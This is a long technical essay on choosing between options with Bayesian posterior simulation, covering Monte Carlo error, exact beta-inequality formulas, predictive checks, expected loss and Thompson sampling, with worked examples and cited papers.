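The analyst can treat simulated results as data within a round because, on average, they don't change the estimate, and the analyst discards them when the round ends. For example, B's predictive success rate is 0.6. It rises to 4/6 after a simulated success and falls to 3/6 after a simulated failure, and 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 is 0.6 again. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Because a success rate must stay between 0 and 1, the estimate settles as the simulation goes on, at a value that differs from run to run.

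Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, credit Joseph Doob with proving in 1949 that the values at which the runs settle follow the posterior distribution. They illustrate this with ten normal outcomes of known variance 1 and a standard normal prior, which give a posterior for the average with mean 1.84 and variance 1/11. They then simulate 1,000 more outcomes one at a time, updating the posterior mean after each. The final means from many runs have almost the same distribution as the posterior. Their variance is 1/11 − 1/1,011, about 1 percent smaller than the posterior variance, and the gap shrinks toward zero as more outcomes are simulated.

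Like Cai and colleagues, Fong and colleagues treat uncertainty about an option's average as uncertainty about unobserved outcomes. They conclude that an analyst can start from a rule for predicting the next outcome, with no prior or likelihood, as long as the predictions satisfy a martingale condition, which makes the simulations converge. The simplest rule picks a past outcome, observed or simulated, at random. For B, this amounts to drawing from an urn that starts with two success balls and one failure ball, and the long-run success rates follow Beta(2, 1). The rule fails for an option with three successes in three tries, because every simulated try would succeed and the option would appear to have a success rate of exactly 1.

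Cai and colleagues apply one-at-a-time simulation to several options. They set up a table with a row for each option and a column for each use, enter the outcomes already observed, and fill each empty cell with a random draw conditioned on everything in the table so far. The empty cells can be filled in any order. Each completed table is one round of the algorithm, and the option with the highest row average wins that round. The justification uses only the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so it holds even if an option's outcomes drift over time and no fixed rate exists. The method also works with predictors that don't provide a posterior over parameters, such as neural networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence.

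The draws have to be random. If the analyst always entered the most likely next outcome, every simulated try of B would succeed, because B's estimated success rate starts at 0.6 and would rise with each success. Similarly, every try of A would fail, because its rate starts at 0.404 and would drop with each failure.

### Why outcomes in a round must share their parameters

The most damaging mistake is to draw the m outcomes independently from the predictive distribution of the next outcome. Each outcome is then a valid forecast on its own, but their joint distribution is wrong because each comes from a different value of θ. If s² is the posterior variance of an option's average and σ² is the variance of single outcomes, the average of m outcomes that share one θ has variance s² + σ²/m. Giving each outcome its own θ changes this to (s² + σ²)/m. The uncertainty about the option's true average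 then shrinks as m grows, and the simulated average settles on the predictive mean, even though simulating more outcomes provides no information about the real option.

In the normal example from the previous section, the probability that option 1 wins at m = 1,000 should be 0.91, but independent draws put it above 0.9999, which is nearly the probability for an analyst who knows both averages exactly. At m = 10 the right and wrong procedures both give 0.67, so testing the program on a small m wouldn't reveal the mistake. In the running example, independent draws at m = 100 give A about a 0.2 percent chance of doing better than B, instead of the correct figure of about 20 percent.

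The mistake is easy to make because statistical software often returns one simulated outcome for each posterior draw. These outcomes are suitable for questions about the next outcome. But an analyst who averages a thousand of them to predict the result of a thousand uses is mixing a thousand values of θ.

The two coins from the previous section, one fair and one that always lands on the same unknown side, are the most extreme example of this problem. Both have the same forecast for the next toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 with the fair coin and 1 in 2 with the fixed one. If we simulate a very large number of uses by drawing independently from that forecast, both coins appear practically certain to beat the option that succeeds 40 percent of the time, although the fixed coin's real chance is 50 percent.

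Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, study this difference between one-step predictions, which cover a single outcome, and joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together. They prove a bound on what a poor joint prediction can cost. Suppose the reward from a decision lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the next τ outcomes. Someone who chooses the best action according to an approximate joint prediction then loses, on average, at most

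$$\sqrt{2\,d_\tau},$$

where d_τ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximate distribution of the τ outcomes is from the exact one. For an analyst who treats the fixed coin as fair, d_τ works out at (τ − 1) ln 2. It is zero for one toss, so the bound guarantees a perfect decision about the next toss. For two tosses it is 0.69, which makes the bound 1.18, more than the largest possible loss, and the guarantee is gone.

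Joint predictions can also matter when each option is used only once. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films to a new customer and wants the customer to enjoy at least one. The customer is equally likely to be either of two types. Film 1 almost certainly pleases the first type and almost never the second, and film 2 does the reverse. Film 3 pleases the first type with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.5, and film 4 does the reverse. Overall, the customer has a 62 percent chance of enjoying film 3 and the same chance for film 4, compared with 50 percent each for films 1 and 2. A service that scores the films separately therefore recommends 3 and 4, which leaves a 13 percent chance that the customer likes neither. If it recommended films 1 and 2, the customer would almost certainly enjoy one of them. A service that treated the four forecasts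 as independent would put that chance at only 75 percent.

### Options that share parameters

A and B have separate data and separate priors, so a rate for A from one round can safely be paired with a rate for B from another. The pairing matters when the options have something in common, as they often do. Russo and colleagues describe a commuter choosing between routes through a road network, where a route's expected time is the sum of the expected times on its stretches of road.

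Suppose two routes cross the same bridge. The posterior standard deviation is 3 minutes for the average time on the bridge and half a minute for the average time on the rest of each route. The first route is expected to be one minute faster. Within any one draw, both routes have the same bridge time, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the first route is faster on average with probability 0.92. If the analyst takes the first route's time from one draw and the second route's from another, the bridge times no longer cancel and the calculated probability drops to 0.59. Mixing draws can also make a difference look more certain than it is. This happens when the data determine the sum of two effects more precisely than either effect alone, because one effect is then high in the draws where the other is low.

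The safe rule is to treat each row of posterior draws as a unit. To estimate the probability that one predicted outcome exceeds another, Stan's chapter compares the two within each draw, scores the draw one if the first is larger and zero otherwise, and averages the scores.

To predict results at a clinic that was in none of the past studies, the analyst draws the overall effects and τ, the spread between clinics, from one row. The analyst then draws the new clinic's own effects, followed by its m patients, who all share those effects. Drawing a new clinic for every patient would average away the differences between clinics, making the result look as certain as a forecast for the average clinic.

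The 16.2 percent chance that A succeeds and B fails assumes that the two results are independent once the success rates are fixed. They may not be, because the same easy cases might succeed with either option. With the same success rates, the chance that A succeeds where B would have failed could be anything from 0 to 40 percent, and results from people who each received only one option can't narrow that range. The 40.2 percent figure, which splits ties evenly, is the same however the two results are related, because it depends only on the difference between the two rates.

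### Checking simulated data against the real data

All of these draws rely on the assumption that the model describes the data. A posterior predictive check tests this assumption. For each posterior draw, the analyst simulates a data set as large as the real one and calculates a summary of it, such as the mean or the largest value. If the real data's summary is very unusual among the simulated summaries, *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) treats this as a sign that the model fits badly.

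Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* fits a Poisson model to counts that are far too spread out for it. The counts come from a distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, whereas a Poisson distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of 2.2. The model passes a check on the mean, since 49 percent of the simulated data sets have a mean at least as high as that of the original counts. But no simulated data set has a standard deviation as large as that of the original counts.

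A failure like this affects the choice between options. Suppose two page layouts each get 100 visitors, and the first averages 0.5 more purchases per visitor. The Poisson model would give the first layout about a 94 percent chance of having the higher true average. With the real spread of the counts, the chance is about 74 percent.

Checking a summary that the model fits directly is unlikely to reveal a problem. A Poisson model's only parameter is fitted to the mean, for example, so the mean nearly always passes. Stan's documentation recommends choosing summaries that the model doesn't fit directly. For option A, the total of 20 successes is therefore a poor check, but their timing can test the assumption of a constant rate. If 15 had come in the first 25 tries and 5 in the last 25, that assumption would be doubtful, because the first half leads by that much in only about 0.3 percent of simulated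 data sets. A's rate would probably be falling, which would make 0.404 too high a forecast for the next try.

The share of simulated data sets that match or exceed the real summary resembles a p-value, but it is distributed differently. When the model is right, an ordinary p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas this share tends to cluster around 0.5. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks* (2024), a paper on a method called QOI-Check, notes that this happens because the model has already been fitted to the data it is being compared with. A value very close to 0 or 1 is therefore a serious warning, but a value near the middle is only weak evidence that the model fits. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a plot is itself a kind of model fitted to the data and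 can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. For instance, a smooth curve drawn through counts can show values below zero, which are impossible for counts.

The check can't show whether option B's success rate is constant, because B has only three tries and the model gives every order of its two successes and one failure the same probability. B's 80.8 percent chance of being best therefore depends on assuming a constant rate, which can't be tested with B's own data.

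## Estimating the probability that each option is best

An analyst who simulates 1,000 rounds might count 183 wins for A over B, then 204 on running the same program again. The exact posterior probability that A has the better average is 0.192, so the two estimates, 0.183 and 0.204, are each off by about one percentage point. This gap is called the Monte Carlo error, and it arises because each run uses different random draws. The analyst can use a short formula for its typical size to choose how many rounds to run.

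### The estimate and its error

Let I_k(θ) equal 1 if option k has the highest expected outcome under the parameters θ, and 0 otherwise. Such a variable is an indicator. The probability that option k is best is the average of the indicator over the posterior:

$$p_k = \int I_k(\theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta.$$

With N draws θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᴺ⁾ from the posterior, the estimate is the average of the indicator over the draws, or the number of wins divided by N:

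$$\hat p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_k\big(\theta^{(i)}\big).$$

In any one round the indicator is 1 with probability p, so its mean is p. Its mean square is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance, which is the mean square minus the square of the mean, is therefore p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent rounds divides the variance by N, and the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

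For A, p(1 − p) is 0.155 and its square root is 0.394.

| Draws | Standard error | Range that holds 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 16.8% to 21.7% |
| 4,000 | 0.6 points | 18.0% to 20.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 18.4% to 20.0% |
| 155,000 | 0.1 points | 19.0% to 19.4% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. The analyst doesn't know p in advance, but can use its estimate or plan for the worst case, p = 0.5, where the standard error is 0.5/√N. *Thompson, Ulam, or Gauss* (Kaddaj, Pin and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar guarantee for the average absolute error, which with 10,000 draws is at most 0.4 percentage points for any number of options and any posteriors.

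*Bayesian bandits* (2017) estimates the probabilities in the same way and also computes the variance of the indicators. That variance measures how much the indicators differ from one round to another, and it is easy to report by mistake as the error of the estimate. Dividing it by N gives the variance of the estimate.

Small errors matter most when a decision depends on a threshold. Kaddaj and colleagues reanalyse a trial of three drugs for prolonged seizures that would stop early if one drug had a probability above 0.975 of being best. If the exact probability were 0.974, a program estimating it from 10,000 draws would stop the trial about a quarter of the time.

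An analyst may also want to know whether one option's share of wins is really larger than another's. In each round the difference between the two indicators is 1, −1 or 0. Its mean is p₁ − p₂ and its mean square is p₁ + p₂, so the standard error of the estimated difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{N}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between two shares is larger than the formula for two unrelated proportions would suggest, because only one option can win each round. With only A and B, it is exactly twice the error of either share, or 2.5 points at 1,000 draws. In the diabetes network described earlier, pioglitazone had a 23 percent chance of being the best of ten drugs and metformin had 15 percent. At 1,000 draws, the standard error of that gap would be 1.9 points, so more draws would be unlikely to reverse the order. If the shares were 23 and 22 percent, the gap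 would be two standard errors wide only after about 18,000 draws.

### Ties

Two success rates drawn from beta posteriors are practically never equal, so ties don't affect the comparison of long-run averages. Simulated outcomes tie often, and definitions of the indicator treat ties differently. Scott gives a 1 to every option that reaches the maximum, while Kaddaj and colleagues require an option to beat all the others. Both define the indicator for expected outcomes, where the difference doesn't matter. For the next single outcome of A and B, Scott's definition would give 64.2 and 83.8 percent, which add up to 148, and the strict definition would give 16.2 and 35.8 percent, which add up to 52. Splitting each tie equally gives 40.2 and 59.8 percent. Checking that the probabilities sum to 100 percent is a quick test of any program.

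Splitting ties also changes the standard error, because a round can now score one half. For A's next outcome, the standard error at 1,000 draws is 1.1 percentage points, whereas √(p(1−p)/N) gives 1.6. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √N gives the correct standard error for any scoring rule.

### The exact answer for two options

When the posteriors for A and B are beta distributions with whole-number parameters (a_A, b_A) and (a_B, b_B), one can calculate, without simulation, the probability that each option has the higher average. A value from B's posterior, Beta(3, 2), can be generated by drawing four uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the third smallest. In general, one draws a_B + b_B − 1 numbers and keeps the a_B-th smallest.

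The third smallest of four numbers lies below some value x exactly when at least three of the four do. Each number lies below x with probability x, so the chance that B's rate is below x is the chance of at least three successes in four tries of an option that succeeds at rate x. If x is A's unknown rate, averaging this chance over A's posterior gives the probability that A has a higher rate than B. That probability equals the probability that A succeeds in at least three of its next four tries.

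That count follows the beta-binomial distribution. With n = a_B + b_B − 1, the general formula is

$$P(\theta_A > \theta_B \mid y) = \sum_{j=a_B}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\,\frac{\mathcal{B}(a_A + j,\; b_A + n - j)}{\mathcal{B}(a_A, b_A)}, \qquad \mathcal{B}(u,v) = \frac{(u-1)!\,(v-1)!}{(u+v-1)!}.$$

For the example, the chance of exactly three successes is

$$4 \times \frac{21 \times 22 \times 23 \times 31}{52 \times 53 \times 54 \times 55} = 0.161,$$

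and the chance of four is 0.031. They add up to 0.192, which agrees with Thompson's sum. Thompson wasn't the first to find such a formula. According to Kaddaj and colleagues, Liebermeister had derived one in 1877.

*Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing* (Miller, 2015) gives four equivalent formulas for the probability that one option beats another. The number of terms in each equals one of the four parameters, so a programmer can pick the shortest. The paper also gives formulas for three and four options and for counts such as sales per day. Because the factorials soon become too large for a computer's number format, Miller advises working with logarithms. *Exact Calculation of Beta Inequalities* (Cook, 2005) shows that an exact answer exists as long as at least one of the four parameters is a whole number.

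The formula also gives the exact value for the two curves behind Scott's figure of around 18 percent, Beta(20, 30) and Beta(2, 1). Here n is 2, and A has to succeed in both of its next two tries:

$$\frac{20}{50} \times \frac{21}{51} = 0.165.$$

With the 1,000 draws in his plot, the standard error is 1.2 points. An error of 1.5 points or more in either direction occurs in about one run in five, so the published figure is consistent with ordinary simulation error. Scott's second plot replaces B's curve with Beta(20, 10) and gives 0.8 percent. The exact value is 0.92 percent and the standard error is 0.3 points, so this figure is also consistent with simulation error, although the standard error is large relative to the probability being estimated. An analyst who wanted to know whether the chance was nearer 0.5 or 1.5 percent would have needed more draws.

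### Three or more options

An option is best if its rate is x and every other option's rate is below x, for some x. If the posteriors are independent, the probability that option k is best is

$$p_k = \int f_k(x)\prod_{j \neq k} F_j(x)\,dx,$$

where f_k is the density of option k's average and F_j(x) is the probability that option j's average is below x. However many options there are, this is a single integral over one variable, and standard software can evaluate it to many decimal places.

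If we add a third option, C, that nobody has tried, its posterior is still the uniform prior, so F_C(x) = x. Working out the integrals gives A an 8.3 percent probability of being best, B 54.0 percent and C 37.7 percent, with C's share coming entirely from the prior.

*Numerical Computation of Stochastic Inequality Probabilities* (Cook, 2003) timed the two-option version of this integral against simulation. For 100,000 pairs of beta distributions, with a target accuracy of one percentage point, integration took 0.28 seconds and simulation took 808 seconds. Cook warns that an automatic integration routine can step over a very narrow peak and miss most of the area, and recommends finding the peak first and splitting the range around it. Speed matters because designers may simulate a trial thousands of times and compute the probability after every patient. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston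 used thousands of processor-hours to compute this one function, according to *Beta inequalities with integer parameters* (2021).

Kaddaj and colleagues found numerical integration slow, probably because they used a routine that integrates over both success rates at once. They offer an exact algorithm for any number of options with whole-number beta parameters. It starts from a case with a known answer and adds one patient at a time, updating the probabilities with a short formula after each. The algorithm took 281 seconds for 10,000 simulated runs of the seizure trial, with an update after every patient once the first 300 had been assigned equally. Estimating the probabilities by simulation, with 10,000 draws per update, took almost 14 hours. The algorithm's computation slightly more than doubles with each extra option, and for 13 or more options they mostly recommend simulation.

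Replacing each beta posterior with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance is even faster, but less safe. For A and B it gives 17.6 percent instead of 19.2, and more computing does not remove the difference. Kaddaj and colleagues found that the error can exceed 10 percentage points in trials with more than about 110 patients. The largest errors come from very lopsided data, such as 85 successes and 8 failures against no successes and 7 failures, which a real trial would rarely produce. Even so, when the team used the approximation to decide the result of a simulated 200-patient trial, the false positive rate rose by up to 4.8 points in one design with a nominal rate of 5 percent. With 10,000 draws instead, any change in that rate was too small to detect, and the trial's chance of finding a real difference changed by at most about 2 points.

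### Averaging probabilities instead of counting wins

A count throws information away. If a round draws a rate of 0.38 for A, the chance that B's rate is lower can be computed exactly from B's posterior, and there is no need to draw B at all. For Beta(3, 2) the probability of a rate below x is

$$F_B(x) = 4x^3 - 3x^4,$$

which is 0.157 at x = 0.38. The cheaper estimator draws only A's rate, computes F_B for each draw, and averages the results:

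$$\tilde p_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_B\big(\theta_A^{(i)}\big).$$

Its expected value is also 0.192. The scores vary much less from round to round, because most of them lie between 0.05 and 0.35, whereas the indicator is always 0 or 1. Their standard deviation is 0.080, compared with 0.394 for the indicator. The error is therefore about a fifth as large. It is 0.25 percentage points at 1,000 draws, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 6,300 draws instead of 155,000.

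The gain follows from a rule that splits the variance of any random quantity I in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(I) = E\big[\operatorname{Var}(I \mid \theta_A)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(E[I \mid \theta_A]\big).$$

The left side, the variance of the indicator, is 0.155. The first term on the right, 0.149, is the variance that comes from drawing B at random when A's rate is fixed. Averaging F_B instead of the indicator removes that term and leaves only the second, 0.006. Since neither term can be negative, averaging F_B never increases the error for the same number of independent draws.

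Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization, after C. R. Rao and David Blackwell, who independently proved a related theorem in 1945 and 1947 (*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Their theorem relies on a statistic that captures all the information in the data about a parameter, while the simulation version needs only the inequality above. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) traces the simulation version to work from the 1990s and applies it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers estimate when they train language models.

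It is best to draw the rate of the option with the narrower posterior and average over the other option's rate exactly. Drawing B's rate and computing the probability that A's is higher would cut the error by only about 15 percent, because B's posterior is three times as wide as A's and accounts for most of the variation.

The same method works for future outcomes. We can estimate the chance that A's next try succeeds and B's fails without simulating the tries, by averaging θ_A(1 − θ_B) over the draws. This gives the same 16.2 percent with less than a quarter of the error. The method requires a formula for the probability being averaged. Many regression models lack one for the long-run comparison, but nearly all of them have one for the next outcome.

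### Draws from a Markov chain

The standard error above assumes independent draws. Draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo usually carry less information, and the effective sample size measures how much less. Stan's manual defines it as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t},$$

where ρ_t is the correlation between draws that are t steps apart. The standard error is then √(p(1−p)/N_eff). If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further step, the sum is 1 and the effective size is a third of N. For A's 19.2 percent, 4,000 such draws would have a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 0.6.

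Each indicator has its own effective sample size. *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report* (Vehtari, 2020) fits a straight line to summer temperatures in Finnish Lapland from 1952 to 2013 and takes 4,000 draws from the posterior. The effective size is 2,960 for the probability that the warming exceeds 1 degree per century and 4,426 for the probability that it exceeds 2 degrees. The effective size can exceed the number of draws because some samplers produce successive draws that tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean, so their errors partly cancel. An analyst choosing between options should therefore compute the effective size of the win indicator, which may differ from that of any parameter in the model.

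None of this helps if the chains haven't converged. Four chains of 1,000 draws might give A 10 percent of the wins in three chains and 47 percent in the fourth. The pooled share is 19.25 percent, with a standard error of 0.6 points under the formula for independent draws, but the chains evidently describe different distributions, so the pooled share means little. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains and comparing them with the statistic R̂, which is close to 1 when the spread of the pooled draws matches the spread within each chain. They advise using the draws only if R̂ is below 1.01 and a version of the effective sample size is above 400. The second threshold makes the diagnostics reliable, but at 400 effective draws A's share still has a standard error of 2 points. R̂ can also miss disagreement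 in the tails of a distribution. *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) computes it on indicators of whether a parameter falls below a given value, and the analyst can do the same with the indicator of a win.

### Options that never win

With more than a handful of options, some will usually win no rounds. The estimate and its estimated standard error are then both 0, even though the simulation can't show that the probability is exactly 0. An option with probability p of being best wins none of N independent rounds with probability (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Zero wins in 1,000 draws are compatible with any probability up to about 0.3 percent, and zero wins in 10,000 draws with any up to about 0.03 percent. When the draws come from a Markov chain, the effective sample size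 should replace N. It can't be computed from a column of zeros, so the analyst has to use the effective sample size of a related quantity, such as the difference between two options' averages.

Very small probabilities are normal once there is plenty of data. Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proves that under several simple rules for deciding which option to test next, the posterior probability that a suboptimal option is best falls exponentially as measurements accumulate. For example, multiplying the parameters of Scott's second pair of curves by four, which corresponds to four times as much data at the same success rates, lowers A's exact chance of being best from 0.92 percent to about 1.5 in a million. A would then almost certainly win none of ten thousand draws.

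Counting is a poor way to estimate such a small probability, because a standard error of a tenth of p takes about 100/p draws, which here is more than 60 million. The exact formula or an integral gives the answer directly. Averaging F_B over draws of A always gives a positive estimate, but when the probability is tiny, a few extreme draws supply most of the total. A run may contain none of them, so the estimate can be much too low. The difference between 0.03 percent and 1.5 in a million rarely matters when choosing among options, but it does matter when a system logs the probability of each choice and a later analysis divides by it.

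### More draws and more data

Running more draws makes the simulation more precise but adds no data about the options. A million draws reduce the Monte Carlo error for A to 0.04 percentage points, but A's estimated chance of being best is still 19.2 percent because B has still been tried only three times. *Effective sample size*, a page of course notes from the University of British Columbia, distinguishes computational error, which comes from the finite number of draws, from statistical error, which comes from the finite data.

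Cook's recurrence formulas give the exact change in the probability after one more try of an option. A's chance of being best rises from 19.2 to 33.0 percent if B's next try fails, and falls to 10.0 percent if it succeeds. This change is typically 11 percentage points, about nine times the standard error of a simulation with 1,000 draws. Using a different prior can also change the probability by more than that standard error.

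These comparisons can help us decide how many digits to report. In the temperature example, Vehtari estimates a 99 percent probability that summers have been getting warmer, and calculates that getting the third digit right would take 64 times as many iterations. He suggests considering collecting more data instead. For A and B, 10,000 draws are enough to report "about 19 percent". Trying B is a better use of further effort, since another try of A would only change the figure to 20.5 or 18.3 percent.

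## Turning the draws into a choice

The simulation produces a table with one row per round and one column per option. Each entry is that option's expected outcome in that round. Suppose the first three rounds for A and B look like this.

| Round | A's rate | B's rate | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0 |
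| Average | 0.410 | 0.553 | 0.193 | 0.050 |

An option's shortfall in a round is the highest rate in that round minus the option's own rate. There are four common rules for choosing an option from such a table.

1. Highest mean: average each option's rates and choose the option with the highest average. Here that is B, with 0.553 against 0.410.
2. Likeliest best: count the rounds each option wins and choose the option with the most. B wins two of the three.
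3. Lowest expected loss: average each option's shortfalls and choose the option with the smallest average. B's is 0.050 and A's is 0.193.
4. One draw: take a single row and choose its winner, which is B in rounds 1 and 3 and A in round 2.

As the number of draws grows, the mean converges to 0.600 for B and 0.404 for A, the share of wins to 80.8 and 19.2 percent, and the expected loss to 0.023 and 0.219. All three measures favour B. In other problems the rules can favour different options, and the right rule depends on the consequences of a wrong choice.

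### Expected loss

Write μ_i for the expected outcome of option i. The expected loss of choosing it is its average shortfall over the posterior:

$$L_i = E\big[\max_j \mu_j - \mu_i \mid y\big] = E\big[\max_j \mu_j \mid y\big] - E[\mu_i \mid y].$$

The first term on the right is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest expected loss is always the one with the highest mean. In the table above, the two average shortfalls differ by 0.143, and so do the two average rates. Monte Carlo error can't make the two rules disagree when they use the same draws, however few there are.

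Choosing the option with the highest expected outcome is best, on average, for anyone whose gain is proportional to the outcome. Peng, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking and Selection as Stochastic Control*, compare this with a reward of 1 for picking the best option and 0 for picking any other. Each option's expected reward is then its probability of being best, so the right choice is the option most likely to be best. That reward suits someone who wins a fixed prize only for naming the best option. Few practical decisions work like that. For example, a shop that picks the second-best page layout still sells nearly as much.

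The rule extends to picking several options at once. If the value of the selection is the sum of its members' expected outcomes, a buyer who needs three suppliers out of twenty should take the three with the highest posterior means, as in *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection* (2026). Values don't add up this way in the earlier example of recommending films to a new customer, because a second film adds little if the customer already likes the first.

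If the highest mean gives the same answer, the analyst might see no reason to compute the expected loss. The reason is that it also shows how much is still at stake. For B the exact value takes one line. If A's rate is x, B's average shortfall is the area under F_B from 0 to x, which is x⁴ − 0.6x⁵. Averaging over A's posterior gives

$$E[\theta_A^4] - 0.6\,E[\theta_A^5] = 0.03116 - 0.6 \times 0.01391 = 0.0228.$$

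A's expected loss is 0.219, which exceeds B's by the difference between the means, 0.196. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the estimate of B's expected loss is 0.0006.

B's expected loss is the 19.2 percent chance that A is better multiplied by A's average lead in those draws, which is 12 percentage points. A shop that shows layout B to its next 1,000 visitors should therefore expect about 23 fewer sales than if it knew which layout was better and used that one. Ades and colleagues point out that the expected loss of the best current choice equals the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before choosing. A test of the two layouts is therefore worth at most about 23 sales to this shop, and a real test is worth less because it removes only part of the uncertainty.

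*Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) builds a testing plan on this comparison. It chooses the number of observations that minimises the cost of sampling plus the expected loss from a wrong choice, and sets no limit on the probability of being wrong. In one example with very noisy outcomes, the plan with the lowest total cost takes 207 observations. If the true advantage of the better option is 2,000, the analyst picks the wrong option 39 percent of the time. Requiring 95 percent certainty would avoid most of those mistakes, but the extra observations would cost more than the mistakes.

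A small average shortfall can include rare large ones, so some analysts look at the whole distribution. Scott (2014), in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, takes the option that looks best overall, computes its shortfall in every draw, and reports the 95th percentile as the "potential value remaining" in the experiment. For B, the shortfall is zero in four fifths of draws, and the 95th percentile is about 17 percentage points. Scott suggests ending an experiment when this number falls below the smallest difference that matters in practice.

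That stopping rule also works for near-ties. When two layouts are equally good, the probability that each is best may never settle, but the shortfall from choosing either one shrinks towards zero. The experimenter can then stop and keep whichever layout is easier to maintain.

### When the likeliest best has the lower mean

With two options and normal posteriors, the option with the higher mean is always the likelier best. A third option is enough to break the link. Suppose one option's average is known to be exactly 1.0, while each of two others has an average with posterior mean 0.9 and standard deviation 2, independently of the other. The known option is best only if both of the others fall below 1.0, and each does so with probability Φ(0.05) = 0.52:

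$$P(\text{known option is best}) = 0.52^2 = 0.27.$$

The remaining 73 percent splits evenly, so each uncertain option has a 36.5 percent chance of being best. An analyst who counts wins would choose one of them and give up 0.1 per use on average.

Which option wins the most draws depends on the size of the uncertainty. If the standard deviation were below about 0.51, the known option would also be the most likely to be best. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 leaves every option's expected outcome unchanged but shifts wins from the known option to the others. Peng and colleagues note that for normal posteriors, the option with the highest mean is in general the most likely to be best only when the variances are equal. They also prove that choosing the highest sample mean comes to agree with the lowest-loss choice as observations accumulate. The choice of rule therefore matters most when data are scarce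 or very unevenly spread.

The expected loss in this example is 1.29 for the known option and 1.39 for each of the others, so the known option is the right choice for someone who has to decide now. But a loss of 1.29 per use is larger than the known option's average, because one of the uncertain options may well be worth 3 or 4. The uncertain options are therefore worth testing if there is time.

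Even with only two options, the one most likely to be best can have the lower mean if a posterior is lopsided. Suppose a new option has failed on its only try. Under a uniform prior, its success rate has the posterior Beta(1, 2), with mean 1/3. The alternative has a long record and succeeds 32 percent of the time. The new option is better with probability 0.68² = 0.46, so the established one is more likely to be best. The new option still has the higher mean. It can be better by up to 68 percentage points but worse by at most 32, and its expected loss is 0.091, against 0.105 for the established option.

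The win count also depends on how the analyst divides up the options. Suppose a designer makes a copy of page B with a slightly different shade of blue in the footer. The two versions have almost the same success rate in every draw, and each is equally likely to be slightly ahead. They therefore split B's 80.8 percent into 40.4 percent each, while A stays at 19.2 percent. With five versions of B, each has 16.2 percent, and A becomes the option most likely to be best although nothing about A or B has changed. Every version of B still has a mean of 0.6 and an expected loss of about 0.023.

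An analyst can reduce the problem by treating versions that differ by too little to matter as one option. This requires judging which differences matter, and an analyst who can do that can usually compare the expected losses directly.

### Choosing by a single draw

Thompson's rule takes one draw instead of averaging over thousands, and chooses the option that wins it. The rule therefore selects each option with exactly its probability of being best.

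The proof is short. Let θ̂ be the draw, and let I_k(θ) again be 1 if option k is best under θ and 0 otherwise. The analyst chooses option k exactly when I_k(θ̂) = 1. Since θ̂ comes from the posterior,

$$P(\text{choose } k \mid y) = \int I_k(\theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta = p_k,$$

which is the definition of the probability that option k is best. If several options can tie, the same tie-breaking rule has to apply on both sides. The proof makes no other demand on the model, so it covers options that share parameters, provided the analyst draws all of the parameters together. It does need a draw from the actual posterior, and a Markov chain that has not converged would give the wrong proportions.

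Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, note that the rule is also called probability matching. While the posterior stays the same, the rule chooses each option, on average, in proportion to its probability of being best. Suppose a website updates its model once a day and 1,000 visitors arrive before the next update. With a fresh draw for each visitor, the number who see A has a binomial distribution with mean 192 and standard deviation about 12. This repeats the 1,000-round calculation that estimated A's probability of being best, except that each round now also sends a visitor to a page. After the update, the probabilities change, and so do the proportions.

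Five versions of B together still receive 80.8 percent of the visitors, as the single version did, because B's design is better than A's in the same draws as before.

The objection to matching is that it wastes value whenever a decision stands alone. Someone has to guess an event that happens 60 percent of the time. Always guessing that it will happen is right 60 percent of the time. Guessing "yes" on a random 60 percent of occasions is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. In general, the chance that a single draw picks the best option is the sum of the squared probabilities, and

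$$\sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k p_k \sum_k p_k = \max_k p_k.$$

In a single decision, matching is therefore never more likely to find the best option than choosing the option most likely to be best. The two methods do equally well only when every option with some chance of being best has the same chance. For A and B, matching finds the best option 69 percent of the time, while choosing B finds it 81 percent of the time. The next user's success rate averages 0.562 if a single draw decides the option and 0.600 if B is chosen.

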